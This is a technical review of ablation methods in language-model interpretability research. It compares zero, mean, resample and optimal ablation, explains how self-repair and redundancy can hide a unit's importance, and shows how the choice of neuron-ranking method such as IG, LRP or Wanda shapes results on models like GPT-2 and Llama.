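Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with the rest of its activations and produce incoherent results. They designed optimal ablation to keep spoofing as small as possible. For a component *A* and a task with inputs *x* drawn from a distribution *D*, it uses the constant

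a* = argmin_a E_{x∼D} [ L( M_A(x, a), M(x) ) ]

Here M(x) is the intact model's output, and M_A(x, a) is the model's output when *A* is set to *a*. The loss L measures how far apart these two outputs are, not how far either is from the correct answer, and E averages this loss over the task. Li and Janson start their search for a* from the mean.

No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than the constant a*. A resampled activation, for example, is a random choice among constants, so its expected damage is an average of theirs, which cannot be lower than the minimum. Since a* carries no information about the input either, any extra damage from another such method must come from spoofing.

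The unit that averages 10 shows how large this can get. If the loss is the squared change in the margin, the optimal constant is the mean, and the expected loss is 0.16. Resampling doubles that to 0.32. Zeroing raises it to 16.16, of which 16 is spoofing.

Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zeroing.

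The ablation method also changed the ranking of components. As a benchmark, Li and Janson replaced each activation with its value on the same sentence with different names, which keeps the sentence structure intact. The rank correlation with this benchmark was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 for zeroing. So zero ablation can misrepresent both how much components matter and which matter most.

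The replacement can also change how concentrated a computation looks. Li and Janson tested a larger model, GPT-2-XL, by removing the subject from sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". They then restored the original activations of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token and measured how much of the lost probability of the right answer came back. When they removed the subject by adding random noise, the best group of layers recovered 20.2%, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. When they used an optimal constant instead, the computation looked considerably more concentrated, with the best group recovering 42.6% and the middle groups 1.7%.

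Optimal ablation leaves some problems unsolved. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because every possible value of a component might convey something to the rest of the model. The best constant also depends on the task, so if most test items have the same answer, the constant could lower the loss by nudging the model towards that answer.

The best constants are harder to find when several units are ablated together, because the best constant for each unit depends on which others are ablated. Yavuz would have needed a separate optimisation for each of the 4,096 subsets.

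Optimal ablation also measures something narrower than zeroing does. It would rate the unit that averages 10 as almost irrelevant, which is right for finding where the model processes information about its input. Anyone deleting the unit to shrink the model also needs to know about the constant, or the smaller model will fail.

### Where zero and mean ablation agree

Li and Subramani used zero ablation in their main experiments on necessity and specificity. They repeated these experiments with mean ablation, taking the mean over versions of each task's prompts altered to change the right answer.

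The components come from two selection methods, EAP-IG and RelP. In the table, necessity is the damage from ablating the components minus the damage from the random control. The specificity gap is the damage to a task from ablating its own components minus the damage from ablating another task's, in percentage points.

| Components and selection method | Necessity: zero | Necessity: mean | Specificity gap: zero | Specificity gap: mean |
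|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Neurons are far more specific than heads and blocks under either method, so the main conclusion holds. Individual models vary more between methods than these averages do. In Llama-3.2-3B, the specificity gap for neurons chosen by EAP-IG rose from 19.9 points under zero ablation to 32.2 under mean ablation.

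The way the researchers chose their neurons probably explains why the two methods agree here and disagreed on the capital questions. EAP-IG and RelP both multiply a gradient by the difference between a unit's activations on the original and altered prompts, so a unit with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however large that activation is. Yavuz chose the capital-city neurons by the effect of zeroing them, which favours neurons with large, constant activations. For the unit that averages 10, the estimated effect of zeroing is 10 × 0.4 = 4, but if its activation differed by 1 between the two prompts, its score would be 1 × 0.4 = 0.4.

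Li and Subramani also measured how consistently the same units matter across examples. They took the highest-scoring 10% of units on each of 1,000 examples, and counted a unit as part of the task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of these sets. With EAP-IG, the circuit made up 88.6% of a typical example's set for heads and blocks, but only 3.9% for neurons. With RelP, the figures were 78.4% and 4.5%. Ablating a task's neuron circuit therefore doesn't remove most of the neurons that score highly on a typical example.

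This can produce a misleading null result. Li and Subramani repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B using features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The task was to work out which person in a sentence receives something. Ablating the 256 features in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top-scoring features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani concluded that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples.

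### Whether a single neuron is worth ablating

Many researchers moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders because of superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neuron. If so, ablating one neuron would damage several unrelated abilities and remove only part of each.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles", and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact percentages depend on what counts as a single job. Even if the estimates are right, zeroing a neuron on every token removes both poles, and so possibly two jobs.

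A demonstration in the essay prompted Yavuz's work. Removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a *Lion King* riddle from Scar to Simba. The probability of Scar was 0.24 after this removal, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons were removed. Yavuz points out that the essay does not specify how Goodfire removed the neurons. If Goodfire set them to zero, some of the effect could have come from losing a constant the neurons supplied, and a random control would not reveal that.

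In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An experimenter who ablated this neuron and saw the model do worse on these two unrelated subjects might wrongly conclude that the neuron had two functions, when it makes the same contribution to both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

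They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so ablating only one of them may not reduce performance.

Sparse autoencoders may not offer better units to ablate than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features. In Li and Subramani's test on Gemma-2-2B, the specificity gap was similar for both, at 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons.

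Researchers also dispute how few neurons a model needs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks. They zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the blocks chosen for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A neuron zeroed on one token may be among the strongest on the next, so this result does not mean that 92% of the neurons are dispensable.

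In the reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest model's dependence is therefore more concentrated as a share of its neurons, but spread over about 20 times as many of them.

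## When the rest of the model makes up for the loss

Whatever value replaces a unit, the rest of the network keeps running and may hide the loss.

### Two units that can each do the job

Take the earlier example of a model that needs only one of two units, A and B, to be on. If each activation is either 0 or 1, the signal reaching the output is

s = A + B − A × B

Suppose A and B are both on for every question. Zeroing either one leaves s at 1, but zeroing both takes it to 0. Gradients miss this dependence, as single ablations do, because while B is 1, a small change in A doesn't change s.

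This is standing redundancy, in which B does the same thing before and after the loss of A. Self-repair produces the same drops in a different way. Suppose B sits in a later layer than A and switches on only when A is off, so that B = 1 − A. In the intact model A is 1 and B is 0, but ablating A turns B on.

| | Standing redundancy | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| B in the intact model | 1 | 0 |
| B after zeroing A | 1 | 1 |
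| Answer after zeroing A | right | right |
| Answer after zeroing B | right | right |
| Answer after zeroing both | wrong | wrong |
| Answer after zeroing A and holding B at its intact value | right | wrong |

The two models show the same drop as each other under single ablation, and again under joint ablation. To tell the models apart, an experimenter has to record B's value after ablating A, or hold B at the value it has in the intact model and check whether the model still performs well without A.

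A joint drop much larger than the sum of the single drops suggests that units compensate for one another, but it could also mean that small disturbances add up until the network fails. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separated these possibilities in an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which also move information between image patches. Mean-ablating one block lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points, depending on model size. Ablating all the blocks of one type lowered it by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of their single drops.

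As a control, they added disturbances of the same size in the same places but shuffled them across channels, so the disturbances no longer matched what the blocks had computed. The damage from these compounded far less, so blocks of the same type do seem to make up for each other's loss. For pairs of neighbouring blocks, however, a control that preserved the alignment between the two disturbances reproduced most of the excess damage. The drops don't show whether the remaining blocks changed their output.

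Testing every combination of neurons is impractical. The 229,376 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B form about 26 billion pairs, before counting larger groups. So when a vision-language model such as PaliGemma or Qwen2-VL seems robust to the loss of a few units, untested redundancy may be the reason.

### Self-repair in language models

Researchers first noticed self-repair by comparing two measures of a component's importance. One is its direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the predicted word's score. The other is how much that score falls when they ablate the component and let everything after it respond. One would expect the fall to be at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers also lose an input.

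*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when a layer was ablated, the predicted word's score often fell by less than the layer had contributed. The experiments used a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts, and replaced the outputs of whole layers with their outputs on other prompts. Later attention layers partly compensated, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the predicted word's score, lowered it by less. These responses were strongest when a middle layer was replaced, and they then restored about 70% of the lost score.

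In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the right word's score when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect on that score. If a head adds 0.5 to the score directly, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3.

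"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found two causes of this compensation. The first is that removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation enlarges everything that remains. This made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though the paper treats that figure as a rough guide. The second is a small number of feed-forward neurons that normally cancel part of the head's contribution. If a head adds *x* to the score and these neurons respond by subtracting 0.7*x*, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3*x*.

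The repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the original effect, so the model did better without the head. The neurons involved also varied. For one head in a small model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

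### The dose that an ablation delivers

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose an explanation for this compensation that begins with how far each replacement value moves the ablated unit.

Researchers asked four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted, and kept the pairs that a model judged correctly. They measured the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one.

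For a given prompt, let *m* be the midpoint between the unit's activations on the prompt and on its partner, and let *D* be the partner's value minus the prompt's own. Replacing the activation with a value *v* then delivers the dose

dose = 2(*m* − *v*) / *D*

A dose of +1 leaves the unit unchanged. A dose of 0 makes its value neutral between the two verdicts, and a dose of −1 gives it the value for the opposite verdict.

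Suppose a unit's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Then *m* is 4 for both statements, while *D* is −4 for the true one and +4 for the false one.

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6, the value on the true statement | +1 | −1 |
| 4, the midpoint | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5, the average over the dataset | −0.25 | +0.25 |
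| 2, the value on the false statement | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

Zeroing this unit does more than remove its signal, because zero lies beyond the value the unit takes on the false statement. The change therefore signals the wrong verdict on the true statement and strengthens the signal for the right verdict on the false one. All the extra errors could then fall on true statements, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

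Mean ablation comes closer to removing the signal here, but not on every pair. If the two activations were 4.1 and 3.9, the same average of 3.5 would give a dose of −5 on the first prompt, because the formula divides by a small difference. The activation would move by only 0.6, however, so a large dose is not always a large disturbance. The largest dose from mean ablation in the study was 5.1 in size.

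With resampling, the dose depends on which prompt supplies the value. A prompt with the same verdict gives a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing, while one with the opposite verdict gives a dose near −1, which reverses the unit. Averaging the results mixes these two cases. Zero, mean and resample ablation can disagree partly because they use different doses.

### Counterweights and relays

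Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later parts of the model respond to the dose. They held an important neuron at a chosen dose, replaced the activation of one later unit with the value it takes on the partner prompt in the same altered model, and recorded how far the margin fell. This fall is the later unit's contribution, *E*. It is positive if the unit supports the right verdict and negative if it works against it. Across the doses they tested between −1 and +1, *E* roughly followed a straight line:

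*E* = own + γ × dose

The constant, "own", is what the unit contributes when the important neuron pushes toward neither verdict. The slope, γ, is how strongly the unit's contribution depends on that neuron's signal. As the signal weakens, a unit with a positive slope (a relay) contributes less, and a unit with a negative slope (a counterweight) contributes more.

For one neuron in the last layer of the Mistral model, own is −0.39 and γ is −0.40. On the line, its contribution is −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at a dose of 0, and about zero at a dose of −1. Removing the important neuron's signal would therefore raise this neuron's contribution by 0.40. The neuron lowers the margin both before and after the removal, but it would look like a backup because it lowers the margin less afterward.

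In a case like this, the ablation drop still correctly measures how much worse the model is without the important neuron. But it understates that neuron's direct effect, because the rest of the model was already cancelling some of that effect before the ablation.

The straight line helps distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on. A backup with a threshold would contribute the same amount until the signal had fallen far enough, then contribute more. The researchers fitted their lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at +½ and −½, where the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

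### One or two neurons, and what responds to them

One core neuron in the Llama model, and two in each of the other three models, had a large effect on the verdict. Replacing their values with those from the partner prompt removed 52.7% to 56.6% of the total margin. In the Mistral model, for example, the combined margin on a true statement and its false partner fell from 11.59 to 5.03.

Those percentages come from a dose of −1, which removes support for the right verdict and adds support for the wrong one. If the margin falls in proportion to the dose, neutralising the core neurons at a dose of 0 would reduce it by about half as much, or 26% to 28%, which is still a lot for one or two neurons.

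In the models with two core neurons, altering both changed the later units more than altering either one alone. At low doses, the joint change exceeded the sum of the separate changes. When only one was altered, the other still carried part of the signal, so testing them separately would underestimate their combined effect.

The researchers examined 81 later directions across the four models. Of these, 54 were single neurons and nearly all the rest were vectors that attention heads add to the residual stream. Sixty-eight directions had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

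The count of 68 comes from directions the researchers chose because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for the whole model. The test also checked only whether the slope was zero, not whether a straight line fit best. A slightly curved line through the same three points better predicted the responses at the new doses. The researchers acknowledge this and claim only that the response is smooth and close to straight.

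The slopes also seem to reflect how the model is wired. A direction tended to have a steeper slope if its input weights lined up with the core neuron's output (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models). One could therefore use the weights to guess which units will seem to compensate before ablating anything, but not to tell whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay. The same main counterweights appeared in versions of the models without instruction training.

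They tested the law on a task that others had already mapped, using GPT-2 small and the kind of Mary-and-John sentence on which Li and Janson tested optimal ablation. Seven of the ten attention heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier researchers had labelled five of these seven as backups.

### Whether one mechanism is enough

Variation in the size of the change could explain part of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed. They replaced activations with ones from unrelated text, so the change had a different, unknown size at each token, and even a perfectly regular response from the rest of the model would have looked erratic.

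But the evidence is much narrower than the claim. Apart from the GPT-2 test, Ahmad and colleagues studied one true-or-false task and measured the answer at one token. Calculating a dose requires an opposite prompt, which ordinary text usually doesn't have. The law also covers only doses between −1 and +1, because the response levels off beyond a full reversal. Zeroing the unit in the table above produces a dose outside that range.

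Normalisation remains a separate cause of self-repair. It accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes the researchers checked, but they swapped activations instead of deleting them. Swapping doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as deletion does, and they say normalisation can still contribute to self-repair after a deletion. They also don't rule out backups that have almost no connection to the core until an ablation activates them. Counterweights look like the main explanation on this task, but the evidence doesn't support a single mechanism for self-repair in general.

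### Searching for backups

The law describes how a unit responds to the loss of another, but someone looking for backups also needs a way to search the whole model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026) introduces one, which tests each candidate twice:

1. Choose a primary set S of components already known to matter.
2. Ablate a candidate *u* in the intact model and measure how far the output moves.
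3. Ablate S and take the resulting output as a new baseline.
4. Ablate *u* as well and measure how far the output moves from that baseline.
5. Subtract the first movement from the second, and rank the candidates by the result.

In the model with two units, let S be A. Ablating B has no effect while A is present but a large effect once A is removed, so B gets a high score. A unit that never matters scores zero. Before A is removed, B and the unit that never matters could have the same activation, the same gradient and the same drop of zero, so no score based on those three measurements could separate them. The method would find B under both standing redundancy and self-repair, so telling those two mechanisms apart still requires freezing B.

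The main test used the same task in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads normally copy the right name to the output. Ablating all three raised the direct contribution of eight known backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68. The margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, which on its own would suggest that the three ablated heads hardly matter.

The ranking had an AUC of 0.941, meaning that a known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665, and step 4 without the subtraction reached 0.758. When the researchers replaced S with other groups of three heads, matched to S for depth and for the damage caused by removing them, the AUC fell to about 0.40.

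They then ran the freezing test. With the three primary heads ablated, holding the eight known backups at their intact outputs removed another 0.57 of the margin. These heads were therefore changing their output to compensate, as B does in the self-repair model. Holding the method's own top eight heads this way removed 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied widely.

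This result also shows that the word "counterweight" can cover two different behaviors, since both can produce a negative slope. Several of these heads have negative slopes in the dose study, but as a group they already supported the right name in the intact model and supported it more after the ablation. The Mistral neuron, by contrast, only stopped doing harm.

Evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, the ranking agreed with a separate measurement of which heads carried out the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Another test covered heads that continue repeated patterns in eight other models. In all eight, adding the method's choices to an incomplete set of these heads worked better than adding random heads, and in five it also worked better than adding the next-strongest heads of the same kind.

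The method takes little compute because it needs only two evaluations per candidate. Scoring all 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 48 prompts took six minutes. Scoring every neuron of Llama-3.2-3B would need about 459,000 evaluations, far fewer than a search through 26 billion pairs would need.

Its main weakness is that the experimenter has to supply S in step 1. If each of two units fully makes up for the loss of the other, as A and B do, single ablations won't reveal either one as a place to start.

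### Parts that cancel each other

Joint ablation can also miss parts that matter. Suppose one part of a model adds 3 to the score of an answer and another subtracts 3. Removing either one alone changes the score by 3, but removing both leaves it unchanged, so someone who ran only the joint test would conclude that both are unimportant. This is the reverse of the model in which either unit is enough, where single ablations do nothing and only joint ablation does damage.

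Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set a stricter standard that detects both cancelling and redundant parts. For a given input, parts count as unimportant only if any combination of them can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Two parts that cancel fail this test because removing only one of them changes the output. Two redundant parts fail it because removing both changes the output, so at least one of them has to count as important.

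The usual test of sufficiency is weaker, because ablating everything outside a chosen set at once checks only one of the possible combinations.

Checking every combination is impossible for all but the smallest sets, since even 20 parts have more than a million subsets. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore sampled some combinations at random and used gradients to search for those that would change the output most.

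They applied this to a language model with 67 million parameters. The parts were pieces of its weight matrices instead of neurons, and about 10,000 of these pieces were in active use. Their method marked an average of only 205 as having any importance at a given token. When they removed random amounts of the rest, prediction error rose only from 2.71 to 2.84.

The search for harmful combinations gave a very different result. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by the KL divergence between the altered and original outputs, which is 0 when the two are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25.3 after 160. Parts that seemed dispensable under random removal were not dispensable in every combination, so the decomposition fell well short of the standard. The researchers say it is not robust to a search of that strength, though they argue that complete robustness would not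 necessarily be desirable.

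## How the choice of neurons changes the result

Nobody can test every combination of units, so experimenters rank the units with a rule, called a selector, and ablate those at the top. The result then depends on the selector as well as on the model. Suppose a model relies on 3 of its 1,000 units. Ablating the top ten ruins the model if the selector ranks those three first, so the model's dependence looks concentrated. The same dependence looks distributed if the selector ranks them around 400th, because ablating the top ten then does nothing.

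### Ways to rank units

The most direct way to choose neurons is to ablate each one alone and rank them by the drop in performance. Apart from the computation required and the problem of redundancy, a single neuron's effect can be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports a median effect of 0.000024 on the prediction error of a model with 250,880 neurons, while disturbances the size of a rounding error produced an effect of about 0.0001. Ranking the neurons on different data gave an essentially unrelated order. The separate effects also didn't sum to the joint effect. Across 50 groups of 100 neurons each, the joint effect was positive in 90% of groups, but the sum of the separate effects was negative in all of them.

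Most researchers therefore use a cheaper score. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared seven selectors:

- Random ranking serves as a control.
- Magnitude is the average size of the weights that feed a unit.
- Wanda multiplies each of those weights by the typical size of its input, then adds up the results.
- Mean activation is the average size of the unit's output, ignoring its sign.
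- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's prediction error and works backwards, dividing each layer's share among the units that contributed to it.
- Integrated gradients (IG) adds up gradients while the activations move from zero to their actual values.
- The consensus ranking averages a unit's LRP and IG ranks.

The last three are attribution methods, which estimate how much each unit contributes to the output. IG can detect some dependence that an ordinary gradient misses. In the earlier example, where the output is A + B − A × B, the gradient for A is 1 − B, which is zero when B is on. IG instead averages the gradient as both units rise from 0 to 1 together. The gradient falls from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5, so IG attributes half of the output to each unit.

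Other selectors, such as class selectivity or the sparse probe used on the vision-language model LLaVA, score units by what they respond to. A high score doesn't show that the model uses the unit. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares a ranking based on ablation with one based on how much a unit's activation reveals about the correct label, and notes that the two can disagree because they measure different properties.

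### Removing the least important rows

Eswar and colleagues ablated rows of weight matrices in five language models. Each row produces one number per token, so setting the row's weights to zero makes that number zero at every token. Zeroing a row of the gate or up projection switches off one neuron. Zeroing a row of the down projection removes what one feed-forward block adds to one hidden dimension. The researchers also included the rows of the attention blocks, for a total of 1,376,256 rows in Llama-3.1-8B.

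They ranked all of a model's rows together, then zeroed a given percentage from the bottom of the ranking or from the top. They measured the damage by perplexity, which comes from the average prediction error *L* over a text of *T* tokens:

L = −(1/(T−1)) × Σ log P(next token | the tokens before it)

perplexity = e^L

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The intact Llama-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 10.58. Its vocabulary contains about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000.

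Removing a good selector's lowest-ranked rows should do little damage, and removing its highest-ranked rows should do a lot. The validity gap is the difference:

gap = perplexity without the top rows − perplexity without the bottom rows

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of the rows zeroed. Accuracy is the average over eight question-answering and language tasks, on which the intact model averages 67.1%.

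| Selector | Perplexity without bottom 30% | Perplexity without top 30% | Validity gap | Accuracy without bottom 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | −116,854 | 31.6% |
| Magnitude | 1.05 million | 2.03 million | 976,135 | 30.8% |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 615,995 | 28.5% |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 790,875 | 29.9% |
| LRP | 830 | 8.32 million | 8.32 million | 29.2% |
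| IG | 97.8 | 1.40 million | 1.40 million | 38.3% |
| Consensus | 66.1 | 1.54 million | 1.54 million | 39.2% |

With any of the first four selectors, removing the rows ranked least important leaves the model worse than uniform guessing. IG and the consensus ranking do far better, but accuracy still falls by more than 27 points. LRP has the largest validity gap, yet removing its bottom-ranked rows reduces accuracy about as much as removing random rows.

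The gap is a poor summary because almost all of it comes from the perplexity of the model without its top rows, and a model's exact perplexity means little once it has collapsed. For example, removing three different random sets of 30% of the rows from Llama-3.2-1B gave perplexities of 359,560, 578,339 and 707,057. Wanda's gap was negative in two of the five models, which Eswar and colleagues interpret as Wanda ranking rows in the wrong order, but removing either end of the ranking destroyed both of those models.

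The ratio of the two perplexities is more informative because it compares the average prediction errors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio is about 23,000 for the consensus ranking, 14,000 for IG and 10,000 for LRP, compared with 7 for mean activation and 3 for Wanda.

### Stable rankings that pick the wrong rows

A ranking can come out nearly the same on different data and still be poor at finding rows that the model can do without, so stability alone is not a reason to trust it. Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows of Llama-3.1-8B with 8 text samples and again with 128. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.994 for mean activation and 0.9998 for Wanda, compared with 0.965 for IG, 0.945 for the consensus ranking and 0.913 for LRP. Yet mean activation and Wanda were much worse at finding rows that the model could do without.

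A ranking can be stable because it depends little on the data. Ranking by magnitude uses no data, so it is perfectly stable, but removing the rows it ranks lowest raises perplexity above one million. Low stability is still a warning sign, as with the noisy single-neuron rankings. Eswar and colleagues conclude that a ranking doesn't need to be stable to be valid, but even their least stable selector had a correlation above 0.9.

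Mean activation fails partly because it doesn't account for how the rest of the model uses a neuron's output. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.1 and each unit of activation adds 50 to the right answer's score, while another has an activation of 10 and each unit adds 0.1. The first contributes 5 and the second contributes 1, but mean activation ranks the second higher. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* compares eight scoring methods and supports combining the size of an activation with the prediction's sensitivity to it.

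But scores based on activations can do much better than they did in this test. The original version of Wanda, from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), scored individual weights and compared each one only with others feeding the same unit. Removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B this way lowered average accuracy on seven tasks only from 60.0% to 54.2%. Eswar and colleagues instead added the scores within each row and ranked rows from every layer together.

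An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, warned that scores vary greatly in size between layers, so they rescaled each layer's scores to a common mean and spread before comparing them. Kara laouar, Bouyahiaoui and Boutorh (2026), in *TriSP*, did the same when they removed 30% of Vicuna-7B in whole neurons and attention heads. Pruning raised the model's perplexity from 6.78 to 11.26 with a score based on activations and weights, to 12.17 with one that also used gradients, and to 10.95 with a combination of the two scores.

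Their activation score also used a neuron's outgoing weights, which determine how strongly it affects the residual stream, while the version of Wanda that Eswar and colleagues tested used incoming weights. Mean activation and Wanda failed when neurons were ranked across the whole model, but this does not show that every selector that uses activations would fail.

### The right layers or the right rows

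An attribution method could do well just by removing rows from layers that matter less. To check this, Eswar and colleagues counted how many rows each method removed from each layer, then removed the same number from each layer at random. The table compares the resulting perplexities with those from removing the rows each method ranked lowest.

| Model and method | Method's own bottom 30% | Random rows, same number per layer |
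|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IG | 97.8 | 1,301 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LRP | 830 | 459 |
| Qwen3-8B, IG | 229 | 3,239 |
| Qwen3-8B, LRP | 724 | 649 |

For IG, the control shows that the choice of layers is a large part of the explanation, but not all of it. In Llama-3.1-8B, taking random rows from the layers that IG favoured, instead of from the whole model, reduced perplexity by a factor of almost 600. Choosing particular rows within those layers reduced it by another factor of 13.

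The control for LRP did better than LRP itself in both models. LRP's advantage over random removal at this end of the ranking could therefore come entirely from its choice of layers. Eswar and colleagues compare both controls with the consensus ranking's 66.1 and conclude that the choice of layers doesn't explain that ranking's success. They are right about the consensus ranking, but the comparison obscures the result for LRP.

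Agreement between LRP and IG explains only part of the consensus ranking's success. Averaging LRP's ranks with a shuffled copy of IG's ranks gave a perplexity of 119, much better than the 830 from LRP's ranks alone.

### Damage caused by zeroing

Zeroing 30% of a model's rows may do damage just by putting the model in an unusual state, which is the out-of-distribution problem described earlier. Eswar and colleagues give four reasons why this doesn't explain their results.

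First, they zero the same number of rows at both ends of the ranking and subtract one perplexity from the other. Subtracting doesn't cancel general damage, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss and general damage multiplies it. For example, if the perplexities would otherwise be 20 and 100, damage that multiplies both by 10 widens the gap from 80 to 800. Taking the ratio would cancel the damage, but only if zeroing disturbed the model equally at both ends. That may not be true even with equal numbers of rows, because highly ranked rows may be more active.

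Second, they describe the gap for random rankings as near zero or negative, but it was −116,854 in Llama-3.1-8B and about −3 billion in Gemma-3-12B. These values suggest that the gap is very noisy in collapsed models, but not that zeroing alone consistently favours one end of the ranking.

Their other two reasons come from a separate experiment that edited models to change a particular behaviour. Editing random rows from the same layers did not reproduce the change, and the successful edits preserved much of the models' other performance. These results are good evidence for that experiment, but they don't show how much distribution shift contributed to the perplexities in the table.

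The failure of mean activation is a better argument. Removing the least active rows gave a perplexity of 139,874, compared with 97.8 for IG, yet it should have been the safest choice if the size of the disturbance determined the damage. Distribution shift may well inflate all these figures, but a simple version of it doesn't explain why IG beats mean activation.

One remedy is to retrain the model after each removal. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this for the inputs of image classifiers, and found that performance fell far more without retraining than with it. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and it also changes what the test measures, because a retrained model may learn to manage without units that the original model needed.

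Replacing activations with their averages is a check that takes less compute. An and colleagues' pruning method can do this by adding the removed channels' average contribution back as a constant. When Kara laouar and colleagues tested that method on half of LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity was 29.4 with plain removal and 16.0 with the constant. The constant therefore cut perplexity by almost half without restoring any information about the input. The method selects channels that vary little for removal, so the benefit could be smaller with other ways of choosing channels.

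Li and Subramani compared zero and mean ablation on much smaller sets of neurons. The accuracy drops from the two had a correlation of 0.86 for one method of selecting neurons and 0.80 for the other. Eswar and colleagues used only zero ablation, so the size of the effect in their experiment remains uncertain.

### The best selector varies between models

IG beat LRP at finding dispensable rows in the three larger models, but LRP was better in Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. In Gemma-3-12B, the selectors that failed in the other models did well when only a small share of rows was removed. Removing the bottom 10% by Wanda or mean activation left perplexity at 19.0, the same as in the intact model, while removing the bottom 10% by IG raised it to 57.1. Removing 15% by Wanda raised perplexity to about 15,000.

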